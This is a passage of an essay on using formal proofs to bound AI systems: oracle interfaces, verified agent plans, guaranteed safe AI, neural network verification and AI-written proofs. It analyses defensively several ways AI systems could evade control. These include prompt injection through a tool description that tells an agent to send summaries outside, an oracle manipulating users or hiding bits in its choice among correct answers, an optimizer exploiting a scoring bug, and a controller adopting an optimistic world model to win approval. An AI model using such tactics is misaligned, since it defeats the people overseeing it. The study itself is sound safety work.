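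One proof shows that a processor built from circuits obeying H satisfies M. The compiler's proof shows that M implies L, and the application's proof shows that L implies A. Together they establish that H implies A. Because M and L don't appear in that statement, someone auditing the lightbulb has to read only H and A. This saves a lot of work, because the definition of a programming language can fill a book while A might fit on a page.

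If the compiler's developers and the application's developers used different definitions of the language, their proofs could not be combined, and the engineers would discover the mismatch. This check works only if all the proofs are in the same formal system. If each team uses its own tool, somebody has to copy the language definition from one tool to the other by hand, and no proof shows that the copy is correct.

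A later project did the same for the software of a garage-door opener, including the cryptography that lets only the holder of a private key operate the door. In both projects, the theorem covers nothing beyond the electronics, so it would still hold if the lightbulb's switch started a fire.

How accurate the bottom layer has to be depends on who might exploit its errors. Omohundro thinks weak models often suffice against a typical human adversary, but expects a powerful AI system to look for flaws in the model. A hardware description that is adequate for a lightbulb may therefore be inadequate for a system much better than its designers at finding such flaws.

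A boundary can also be physically small and still be hard to specify. In AI safety, an "oracle" is a system that can only answer questions, perhaps through a single text channel to one person. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warn that most oracles would have a motive to gain influence by manipulating their users through the content of the answers. A boundary should therefore be judged by whether people can state briefly and exactly what may cross it, rather than by how many channels it has.

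### A mathematics oracle that designs its successor

Few interfaces are easier to state than one that accepts only mathematical questions and emits only answers with proofs. One design for a self-improving oracle of this kind uses the following definitions:

- A question is a property Q, and it asks for an object that has Q.
- An answer is a pair (x, π), where x is the object and π is a formal proof that x has Q. A fixed proof checker, V, accepts or rejects the pair.
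- An oracle is a program p. It answers Q within t steps if an idealized computer, running p on Q, halts by step t with an answer in its memory that V accepts.
- The strength of p, written S(p), is the probability that p answers a question within t steps when the question comes at random from a fixed distribution D.

For example, Q could be "x is a whole number between 1 and 8,051 that divides 8,051". The object 83 is an answer if it comes with the calculation 83 × 97 = 8,051.

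Designing a better oracle is one more question of this form. People ask the present oracle for a program p′ such that

S(p′) ≥ s′, and p′ halts within t steps on every question,

where s′ is higher than the present strength. The oracle returns p′ with a proof and switches itself off. If V accepts the proof, people can start p′ and later ask it for a successor of its own. An upper limit on S(p′) would prevent the oracle from improving faster than people intended.

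The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise because the definition of strength counts the answers V accepts, and the proof about p′ therefore doesn't have to establish that whatever V accepts is true. That belief comes from people outside the system. No version starts its successor either, which resembles Weaver's option of letting a successor think but not act.

Proving the strength of p′ is likely to be the hard part. If D is a list of 1,000 questions, p′ can store the 1,000 answers and achieve a strength of 1, yet be useless for anything else. If D covers too many questions to store, the proof has to show in general how often a search succeeds. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a related design for problems with checkable solutions, uses tests instead of proofs. Its optimizer replaces its own code whenever a candidate scores higher on sample problems, after a deduction for program length to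 discourage memorizing answers. The proposal leaves open how large the deduction should be, and a commenter objected that a process that accepts only immediate gains can get stuck.

Tests may be good enough for estimating S(p′), as they are for choosing among safe rewrites. V checks every answer, whichever program found it, and a step counter can stop any program after t steps, so an overestimate would not lead people to accept a false answer.

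An ideal computer is a sensible standard for judging the oracle, because a program gets no credit for seizing more hardware or tampering with the machine it runs on. But p′ runs on a physical machine, and the proof doesn't cover what it does there. It might still probe that machine for weaknesses if a general problem-solving method leads it to. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* considers a milder version, in which a bug in the scoring program awards extra points for an odd pattern of memory accesses and the optimizer learns to produce it. The paper recommends disconnecting the machine from every network until the answer is ready. A layered proof would also help, though it would still rest on a model of the hardware.

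### Choosing among correct answers

Most questions have many correct answers, and the choice among them can convey information, as the order of an email server's messages can. If a program has 100 variables and each could have any of 64 names, the choice of names can encode 600 bits, or 75 characters of ordinary text. The oracle could also choose a chip design that meets the specification but has a weakness the specification doesn't mention. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* considers this unlikely for a system that keeps only immediate improvements, because it would never give up performance now for influence later. This guess about how the search behaves is plausible but unproven.

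People could remove the oracle's choice among correct answers by asking for the first one in alphabetical order. The oracle would then have to prove that no earlier text is correct, which will often be much harder than finding a correct answer.

People could also discard the oracle's answer and read only V's verdict. They can trust an "accept", because the oracle cannot produce a false one. A "reject" means little, because the oracle may have failed to find a proof or withheld one. If they asked for a design, they would learn from an "accept" that a suitable one exists, but they would not get the design itself. For a theorem that somebody has already written down, the verdict may be all they need.

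Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs restrict oracles that answer ordinary questions. A low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of answers, while a counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer. According to *Contest*, a call for good questions to put to these oracles, the added safety means people can no longer ask whatever they like or clarify terms in a long discussion. A counterfactual oracle's answer also describes a world in which nobody saw the answer, so it may not apply to ours.

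None of these restrictions prevents people from asking for something harmful. The property Q could describe a weapon, or a program that pursues some goal without limit, and V would accept a correct answer. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* calls malicious use the biggest danger of its design and concludes that the work would have to be private, although public contributions would probably speed it up. A rule about which questions people may ask would be a separate and much vaguer specification.

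The main limit on the interface's usefulness is that someone has to write the question in logic. The commenter who warned that the search can get stuck also objected that anyone with an airtight specification of a safe AI system would already have solved the problem. The reply was that knowing exactly what to maximize doesn't make anyone able to do it. How much such an oracle helps therefore depends on the field. Mathematicians can often state a theorem long before they can prove it, and AI systems that write machine-checked mathematics show that an interface this narrow can be useful. An oracle would help much less in research where the main difficulty is deciding what to prove.

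### A plan that must pass a check before it runs

Agents that handle mail or files need a wider interface, but it can still be formal. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes that an agent write out its whole plan before it touches any data, and that a verifier check the plan against a policy before anything runs.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of new mail. The model writes:

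```
e = fetch_mail()
s = summarize(e)
return s
```

The names e and s stand for values that don't exist yet. The policy is that nothing obtained from `fetch_mail` may go into the body of a message to an address outside the company. The verifier marks e because it comes from `fetch_mail`, and then marks s because it depends on e. Next it checks every step that sends a message. If the body is a marked value, the address must belong to the company. This plan sends nothing, so it passes.

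An attacker might hide an instruction in a tool's description, telling the model to send every summary to an outside address "for compliance". If the model obeys, it adds the line `send_email(outside_address, s)` to the plan. Since `s` is marked and the address is outside the company, the verifier rejects the plan before the program fetches any mail. The same instruction inside an email cannot add a step, because the plan is complete before the program reads the email. If the plan takes an address from a message, the verifier cannot know the address in advance, so the program has to check it during the run.

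In return, the agent loses the freedom to react. If a user says "answer whatever needs an answer today", the steps depend on the mail, so the plan must contain a branch for each case. Meijer expects planning in code to improve an agent's reasoning, but acknowledges that nobody has formally measured the effect. The policy also doesn't require the summary to be accurate, and Meijer leaves problems inside the summarizing step to conventional filters.

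A second example from Meijer shows how easily a specification can go wrong. A user wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires that neither file exist afterwards. The model generates a shorter plan that meets the specification but deletes every text file (`*.txt`). Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. He adds to the deletion tool's description that it leaves alone every file that doesn't match the pattern.

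This is necessary but not sufficient. With the improved description, deleting `*.txt` still removes both files, so the plan still meets the original request. The request needs its own frame condition:

for every file f other than `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, f exists afterwards exactly if it existed before.

Now the verifier rejects `*.txt` whenever another text file could exist. It can also approve a plan that deletes the two files by name, because the tool's frame condition guarantees that each deletion affects nothing else. An expert can overlook one of these two conditions even in an example a few lines long.

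### What verified plans cost in practice

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on realistic tasks. Language models wrote plans in a small formal language, and an automatic verifier checked that every tool call would be legitimate, that the plan could not get stuck and that every possible run obeyed the policies. The model got up to eight retries to repair a faulty plan. Since a model may depart from its plan, a monitor also checked each call and blocked any that broke a rule. One rule barred an airline's agent from cancelling a reservation without first confirming that the customer had not flown any part of it.

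They tried the system on 207 tasks with four models. These are the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | Completed without safeguards | Completed without safeguards or violations | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
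| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

Soteria had no violations with any model, but its monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation. The gains in completed tasks are therefore better evidence, and they are large for the two service jobs. A verified plan apparently helps an agent finish tasks as well as follow the rules. With files and documents, the unrestricted model completed 30.2% of the tasks, so someone who didn't care about the rules would get over a third fewer tasks completed by using Soteria.

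Language models drafted the formulas and people checked them. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When He and colleagues audited their results, they still found and corrected wrong encodings of some policies and missing formulas for others.

The lightbulb principle also helped here. He and colleagues verified standard procedures such as cancellations once, and larger plans then relied only on each procedure's stated guarantee. Using these procedures, a weaker model produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts. When it had to write each plan in one piece, it succeeded in 38 of 60.

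### A proof for each action

An agent can keep its freedom to react if it proves one action at a time. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, put the agent inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, whose tools are its only way to affect the world. The people concerned agree on a contract, a formal condition that must hold at every moment. Every tool has a model that lists the states its use could lead to. Before each call, the agent must prove that, in every state compatible with what it can see,

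- the tool's model allows at least one outcome, and
- every outcome the model allows satisfies the contract.

One example is a travel agent with a budget of 2,000 euros that has committed 1,600 and wants to book a room for at most 400, including fees. The total afterwards is at most 2,000, so a proof exists. With a cap of 450, the total could reach 2,050, and no valid proof exists. The requirement of at least one outcome prevents a call from passing without any guarantee. If a model allowed no outcomes for some call, "every outcome satisfies the contract" would be trivially true, and the call would pass.

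It matters that the condition covers every outcome. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a solver checks whether the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules can all be true together. The booking with a cap of 450 would pass this check if its exact price were unknown, because the room might cost 300. The two tests agree when the state and the action fully determine the outcome.

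In another episode, the travel agent receives an emailed instruction to send the client's passport to an unapproved address. The Airlock blocks this because the contract allows only the consulate as a recipient, so it doesn't have to detect that the email is an attack.

The contract also requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, but no formula defines a good hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues have both sides agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt, and then treat the model's recorded rating as the truth. This openly isolates the informal judgment, but the theorem then covers only the recorded ratings, so a hotel with doctored photographs could get an 8 and meet the requirement.

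### Bubbles of legibility

Both systems for agents put a formal boundary around software that still deals with people's mail, purchases and travel plans. Chlipala proposes changing the surroundings as well, by creating "bubbles of legibility", parts of the economy that people redesign so that AI systems can reason about them easily. People would find an activity in which machines can make all the decisions, design the place and its machines together, and define exactly what service the bubble provides to everyone else. Unlike the usual AI "box", which is meant to protect the world from the system inside, a bubble mainly protects the system from the complexity of the world.

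His main example is an autonomous factory that occupies a walled block of space. Nobody works inside, so the machines don't need to understand speech or avoid injuring people. They follow fixed paths with markers that are easy to detect, and may hardly need cameras. The software could be in a language no person can read, and could rewrite itself repeatedly, as long as each version comes with a proof that it meets the factory's specification. That specification has to describe the goods and what must not happen, such as toxic fumes leaking through the walls.

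Covering two factories with a single proof can make the specification simpler. Suppose one factory makes bicycle frames and another makes bolts. With separate proofs, each factory needs an exact description of the screw thread. With a single proof, only the finished bicycle needs a specification, so the machines can use any thread that fits and could even switch to a better one overnight. However, a broken bolt might then be hard to replace, because standard threads also make repairs possible. A specification of the finished bicycle omits such benefits unless somebody remembers to include them.

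Heat, noise, waste water and electricity also cross a factory's boundary, and each needs a limit. Chlipala suggests that a group of factories could design and build new ones under common rules. A specification that covers only products and emissions would then permit the group to buy up all the copper in the region. Whoever writes the specification has to think of land and raw materials too, and the list of things to limit may be long.

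Bubbles have other drawbacks. People have to build them from scratch instead of adding AI to an existing plant, and nobody inside will notice a problem that the specification doesn't cover. Chlipala also expects rivals to attempt sabotage. A damaged factory might no longer match its model, and less transparent methods such as deep learning would then regain the advantage.

### Changing the inside freely

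Engineers can preserve a guarantee at the interface by proving the theorem again for each new version, as the factory would. The system's internals can then change less freely than the premise implies, because every rewrite needs a proof, and current neural networks seldom have one.

The Airlock instead checks each action and never examines the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every possible agent, even a malicious one. It must therefore also hold for an agent that rewrites itself between calls, including its weights, without any proof about the rewrite. However, every action needs a proof, and the contract can cover only what the tools' models describe. This seems the more promising way to use a formal interface for today's AI systems.

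With either method, a theorem may stay true but become less adequate. Given the faulty request to delete two files, a weak planner might always delete them by name, so nobody would notice the missing frame condition. A later version that is better at finding short plans would use `*.txt` and destroy the user's other files. The same proof of the same specification would be valid for both planners, but people would have to review the specification again as the system becomes more capable.

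*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* recommends a similar protocol, in which an AI system can affect the world only through code that it has proved correct. It treats this as one layer of defense among several and concedes that a sufficiently capable system could probably escape through side channels. It still recommends the protocol, on the assumption that AI systems will become far better than people at writing proofs before they become that dangerous.

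### AI products that run on ordinary language

Companies mostly sell agents that instead take instructions in ordinary language and connect to whatever tools their customers use. Chlipala argues that this approach cannot lead to full automation with no human review, because requirements in natural language are inherently ambiguous. Customers may not mind, since describing a task in a sentence is much easier than formalizing it.

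Agents increasingly reach their tools through shared protocols, and Ciliberto and colleagues see a chance to build in formal commitments while the standards are still taking shape. The most common protocol, MCP, mainly describes the form of a tool's inputs. *Trustworthy Agents* (2025), from the developers of Bosque, a programming language designed for automatic reasoning, proposes adding conditions that both the agent and a verifier can read, such as a maximum payment. In *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer wants companies to express their business rules in logic so that a solver can check every plan.

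Buyers will have to ask what a supplier means by "verified". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists both theorem proving and a second language model's judgment of a plan as forms of verification.

A likely compromise is to let people and agents talk freely and check only the actions, as He and colleagues did. The 24 formulas for airline service cover only tool calls, so an agent could obey all of them and still wrongly tell a customer that no refund is available. The airline could restrict the agent to approved sentences, but the agent would then be little better than a telephone menu.

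## Neural networks and the physical world

The filter min(q(request), 10) limits the pump's speed to at most 10, whatever program q is. The pump's owners probably care more about whether the tank it fills will overflow. That depends on how much water people draw and whether the level sensor works, and proving anything about a real tank requires first describing it mathematically. Trained neural networks are already mathematical objects, but they are very large, and people rarely know exactly what to require of them.

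### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a numerical bound showing how far the system meets the specification, given the world model.

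For the tank, let Lₜ be the number of liters in it at minute t, pₜ the amount the pump adds during the next minute, and dₜ the amount people draw. The world model is

Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ + pₜ − dₜ, with pₜ between 0 and 10 and dₜ at least 0,

plus the assumption that the sensor reads Lₜ correctly. The specification is that Lₜ never exceeds 5,000. Suppose the controller runs the pump only when the sensor reads 4,990 or less. If the pump runs, the level after a minute is at most 4,990 + 10 = 5,000. If it doesn't run, the level cannot rise. By induction, a tank that starts below the limit never overflows.

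This model allows every possible value of water use, dₜ, instead of predicting it, and the proof covers them all. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same method for human behavior in general, because an accurate model of a person would itself be a very advanced AI system. The drawback is that the method makes systems very cautious. A self-driving car that had to allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment could hardly drive at all.

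"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5, the specification holds in every possible world, so it needs no world model. The pump's rate limit comes close to this, but the tank's limit does not. The paper ranks specifications on a similar scale from 0 to 7, with handwritten rules for limited properties at level 3 and a complete encoding of everything people want at level 7.

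Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to help build models of environments as complicated as an economy, for example by writing them as programs that people can read. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning. If an AI-written model had the same fault, a valid proof based on it would be misleading.

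### A bound on the probability of harm

The proof about the tank no longer applies if rain gets in or the sensor sticks. Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how to allow for such errors. Suppose that in each minute, given that the world model has been right so far, the chance that it goes wrong is at most ε. The chance that it stays right for n minutes is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Whenever it stays right, the theorem applies and the tank doesn't overflow. The probability of an overflow is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

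A year has 525,600 minutes, so with an ε of one in a million, the bound allows a 41% chance of an overflow within a year (1 − 0.999999⁵²⁵⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41). The real risk may be much lower, since many errors in the model would do no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand, ε would have to be about two in a billion.

Multiplying the probabilities requires the condition "given that the world model has been right so far". If ε limits only the overall chance of an error in each minute, the guarantee weakens from (1 − ε)ⁿ to 1 − nε, or from 59% to 47%.

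Engineers cannot prove the value of ε, so they have to estimate it. If they watch tanks for N minutes without seeing an error in the model, they can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/N, provided that those minutes are a fair sample. Showing that ε is below two in a billion this way would take about 3,000 years of observation, or one year with 3,000 tanks. Dalrymple and colleagues object to relying on tests of AI systems because the results may not hold when conditions change. The same objection applies to any estimate of ε based on observation.

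Still, the approach has an advantage for a system that changes often, because the engineers are testing a few simple statements about sensors and rain, not everything the controller might do. A rewritten controller needs a new proof, but the 3,000 years of observation may remain valid.

### What network verifiers prove

If the controller is a neural network, the verifier has to analyze its weights. The usual goal is to prove that the output meets some condition for every input in a region. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 in each color value, and the condition might be that the output is still "stop sign".

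Suppose a tiny network receives a number x between 0 and 10 and sets the pump's rate to

y = h₁ + h₂ + 4, where h₁ = max(0, x − 5) and h₂ = max(0, 5 − x).

Many real networks consist largely of such units, called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with 0. The verifier first works out the range of each part. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 5, so y is at most 14. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 10, because it is calculated as if h₁ and h₂ could both be large at once, which they cannot. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If x is at least 5, then h₂ = 0 and y is at most 9. If x is at most 5, then h₁ = 0 and y is also at most 9. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds the limit of 10.

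Each unit in a neural network can double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so good verifiers calculate tight ranges for the units' values and split into separate cases only where they must.

The usefulness of even a complete proof depends on which inputs it covers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual contest for these tools, which includes a benchmark with small networks that classify sentences. One network recognizes when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers rephrased a sentence in various ways, took the smallest box containing all the resulting points, and required the network to give the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof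 then covers infinitely many points, most of which match no sentence, but a new phrasing can still fall outside the box. The networks often failed to meet this requirement. The best two tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

### The largest networks so far

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 benchmark properties for this network, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. Some properties allowed changes to a single pixel, and others allowed changes to the whole image. Across the main track, the tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases.

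The largest openly released language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. They also use the transformer design, which is harder to analyze. The two networks in the competition's transformer benchmark had at most 76,000 parameters.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million parameters. They show that small changes to the numbers representing the input don't change the model's most likely next word or piece of a word. Proofs for larger changes are not yet possible. Better tools would extend these results, but they wouldn't prove that a model never helps anyone build a weapon, because nobody knows how to define the right set of inputs or the forbidden outputs.

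Special training can make a network easier to verify, but the network becomes less accurate as the range of input changes it must tolerate grows. Ladner and colleagues list several networks that classify small photographs. One that allows for changes of 2/255 classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.0%. For a similar network that allows for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

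A verifier's answer is also weaker evidence than a machine-checked proof. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support an answer with a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, although networks run on rounded numbers. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. The tools themselves may improve quickly. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months by having Claude write the code, and it settled 3,108 cases without a recorded error.

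### After a weight update

Suppose further training multiplies h₁ in the tiny network by 1.1. The old proof is no longer valid, because it used the old weight, and most verifiers would start over. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) shows how to keep part of the work. The tool reuses the cases from the old proof and recalculates the ranges within each. Here, the same two cases suffice, since y is now at most 1.1 × 5 + 4 = 9.5. On image classifiers, the tool was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting over. The paper also proves that the old cases are still enough when the weights change by less than a certain amount.

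This shortcut still requires a calculation for every new version, and a version can fail. If training multiplies h₁ by 1.3, the network returns 10.5 when x is 10, so it breaks the limit and cannot be proved to meet it.

Another approach verifies many versions at once. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with a range. In the example, if training may multiply h₁ and h₂ by anything from 0 to 1.2, y is still at most 1.2 × 5 + 4 = 10, so every update within that range is safe without a new proof. Wider ranges give looser bounds, and the proof fails if they are too wide. Scrivens's test on GPT-2 also relied on a safe region around one version, though with an estimated constant.

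*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that could complement this one. It lets a developer prove that an update stayed within an agreed limit, for instance on its overall size, without revealing the weights. This proof covers only the amount of change, and a small change can still do harm. But combined with a proof that the network behaves as required across the whole range of weights, it would guarantee the behavior too. A system that keeps learning will probably leave any fixed range eventually and then need a new proof.

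Reusing earlier verification work has had only modest success, even when the network doesn't change. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times when a verifier answers a series of related questions about one network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for some networks, a common way of sharing proofs between questions is very unlikely to save any time.

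### The dispute over physical guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only dependable way to control a system more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to make a virus. With the infrastructure they propose, the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesizer and drones would each work only if given a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

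Another proposal is to turn what a network has learned into verified code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this among promising directions but says it will probably capture only part of what a system knows. It compares the system to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that reproduces how she recognizes her mother. A system made only of such code might therefore be good at planning but poor at perception.

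In 2024, Andrew Dickson objected that guarantees about the physical world need models and data that nobody has. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. To prove that a strand of DNA from a synthesizer is harmless, for example, one would need a model of the human body that covers every indirect effect the strand could have, as well as data about the people it might reach. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this point, noting that even a perfect theory of physics doesn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe.

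Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws governing everyday matter are known, and that engineers already have formal models and design rules for the parts they build. As in his reply to the undecidability results, he would have people design systems so that they can be verified. Knowing the fundamental laws doesn't help much, since engineers seldom derive their models from them. They measure how a material behaves and then add a safety margin. But his point about design rules is strong, because a bridge or valve built with a generous margin can be safe even if the model is somewhat wrong.

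The two sides are partly discussing different theorems. Engineers could plausibly prove that a DNA synthesizer never runs without a signed authorization from a biosafety office. Omohundro's reply covers that theorem, which is about a machine they designed. Dickson's objection seems right for the claim that a particular strand is harmless, because that claim is about human biology. A proof about authorization would be valuable, but some person or laboratory would still have to judge whether the strand is harmless.

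The disagreement is therefore about how much danger people can control by securing things they have built. Proofs about chips, synthesizers and locks may be enough if every route to a catastrophe passes through those devices, but not if an AI system can do serious harm by persuading people or by building its own equipment. Omohundro has described his focus as protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, and he accepts that a hidden system gathering its own resources could be a huge problem.

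Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a proof of safety has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs to understand only one that works. They also point out that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can challenge them. That is a good reason to write the model down, but the model may still be inaccurate.

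In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Quinn Dougherty recommends treating proof as only one layer of defense among several. A flawed world model then weakens one layer without making the whole effort pointless. If a proof and a separate alarm each fail independently once in a thousand cases, both fail once in a million. But if both depend on the same level sensor, a single fault can defeat them together, and a capable adversary would look for such a fault.

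### Actions that no earlier version could take

A self-improving system is more likely than a fixed one to behave in ways the world model doesn't cover. Suppose the tank's controller has always run the pump for hours at a time, and a new version switches it on and off rapidly to save electricity. Rapid switching can send pressure waves through a pipe and crack it. The world model contains only volumes of water, so the proof that the tank never overflows would still be valid even if a cracked pipe flooded the cellar.

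The estimate of ε has the same weakness, because it came from observing earlier versions. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to run the pump, and the world model wrongly rates one of them as safe. Suppose this one also looks cheapest, because the model leaves out the damage it causes. A version that compares ten randomly chosen plans has a 1% chance of choosing it, while a version that compares all 1,000 will always choose it. The chance of failure rises from 1% to 100% because the controller searches more plans, even though the world model has not changed.

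Good average accuracy therefore doesn't solve the problem. Yu (2026) similarly concludes in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe to use, and warns that errors can persist through updates. In one of the competition's benchmarks, which involves stabilizing a small drone, a simple neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion replaces the real physics. The best tools settled all 80 cases, but a later controller could learn maneuvers that this network predicts incorrectly.

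One remedy is to confine the system to actions that the model is known to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for theories of physics, by having the specification require the system to stay where the theory is accurate. For the pump, the rule could allow at most one switch per hour. Like the rate limit, this rule is easy to state and to enforce for every future version. But it also rules out the savings from rapid switching until people have tested such switching, so the system can improve only as fast as they extend the tested range.

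The system could instead update the world model as it learns. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a model from experience, along with a simpler symbolic version for proofs, and correct both as they go. But if the system can rewrite its world model, a controller could gain approval for a dangerous plan by adopting a more optimistic model, much as the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by removing the markers. The invariant would also have to cover changes to the model, but no proof can show that a new model matches the world.

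Physical evidence about a new model is slow to collect and sometimes wrong. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot's automatic check can miss a failed grasp, so that the robot learns the mistake and repeats it. Grippers also wear out and sensors drift, which can make a model wrong even if the software hasn't changed. Restoring the previous version after a bad update doesn't repair what the robot has broken. Engineers extending a world model to a new kind of action therefore have to try it first on expendable equipment.

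## What must still be trusted when AI writes the proofs

A guarantee about a real tank needs both evidence about the tank and a proof about its controller. Collecting the evidence still takes as long as it ever did, but proofs became far easier to produce in 2026.

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, proved that its C code meets its specification, and their work shows how much effort such proofs used to take. As Kleppmann recounts in *Prediction* (2025), the 2009 version had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of expert work for each line of C. Requiring a new proof with every rewrite was impractical when proofs took that much work.

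Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of that theorem in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports the same feat for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. For comparison, Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives the human effort behind the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres:

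| Proof | Written by | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | 20 person-years | 200,000 |
| Kepler conjecture | People | About 20 person-years | 500,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI agents with occasional human instructions | 11 days | 13 million |
| Finite simple groups | AI agents directed by Axiom's staff | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The line counts exaggerate the achievement because AI systems write long-winded proofs. Hales mentions a proof of about 500,000 lines that was later pruned to about 200,000. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares hours instead. He uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and supposes that a research page takes 20 times as long. At that rate, people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI did in 17 hours. The first figure is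 hours of labor, the second is elapsed time, and the factor of 20 is a guess, but on any reasonable assumptions the AI took far less time.

### From theorems to changing software

Mathematics is an easier case than software. Claude followed a published proof of Fermat's theorem, but a new program seldom comes with a published argument that it works, so someone has to find the right invariant, as with the pump's property K. This difference matters less now that AI systems also prove theorems nobody had proved before. The bigger problem is that most software has no agreed specification, whereas a theorem has an agreed statement.

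The early results for software are good where a specification is easy to find. Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, without human help. One of its main theorems, quoted in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes 1,276 verified translations that would have taken people an estimated 2.5 person-years to verify. Software could generate the specification for each one because a translation, like a compiler's output, has an original to match. The result is therefore weaker evidence about programs that do something new.

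A theorem stays the same once proved, but a self-improving system keeps changing, and its changes can require new proofs. The Fermat project suggests a way to limit this work. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which and stores each statement separately from its proof. If software is organized this way, a rewrite that changes how a routine works, but not what the rest of the program relies on, needs a new proof only for that routine. A rewrite that changes what other routines rely on can require new proofs for many of them too.

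Even checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, ran out of memory when he tried to check the Fermat proof on his own computer. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A gate on a pump would need much smaller proofs.

Nobody is going to read such proofs either. At ten seconds a line, one person working full time would need about 18 years to read 13 million lines. Confidence in the result therefore depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people think it means.

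### Axioms

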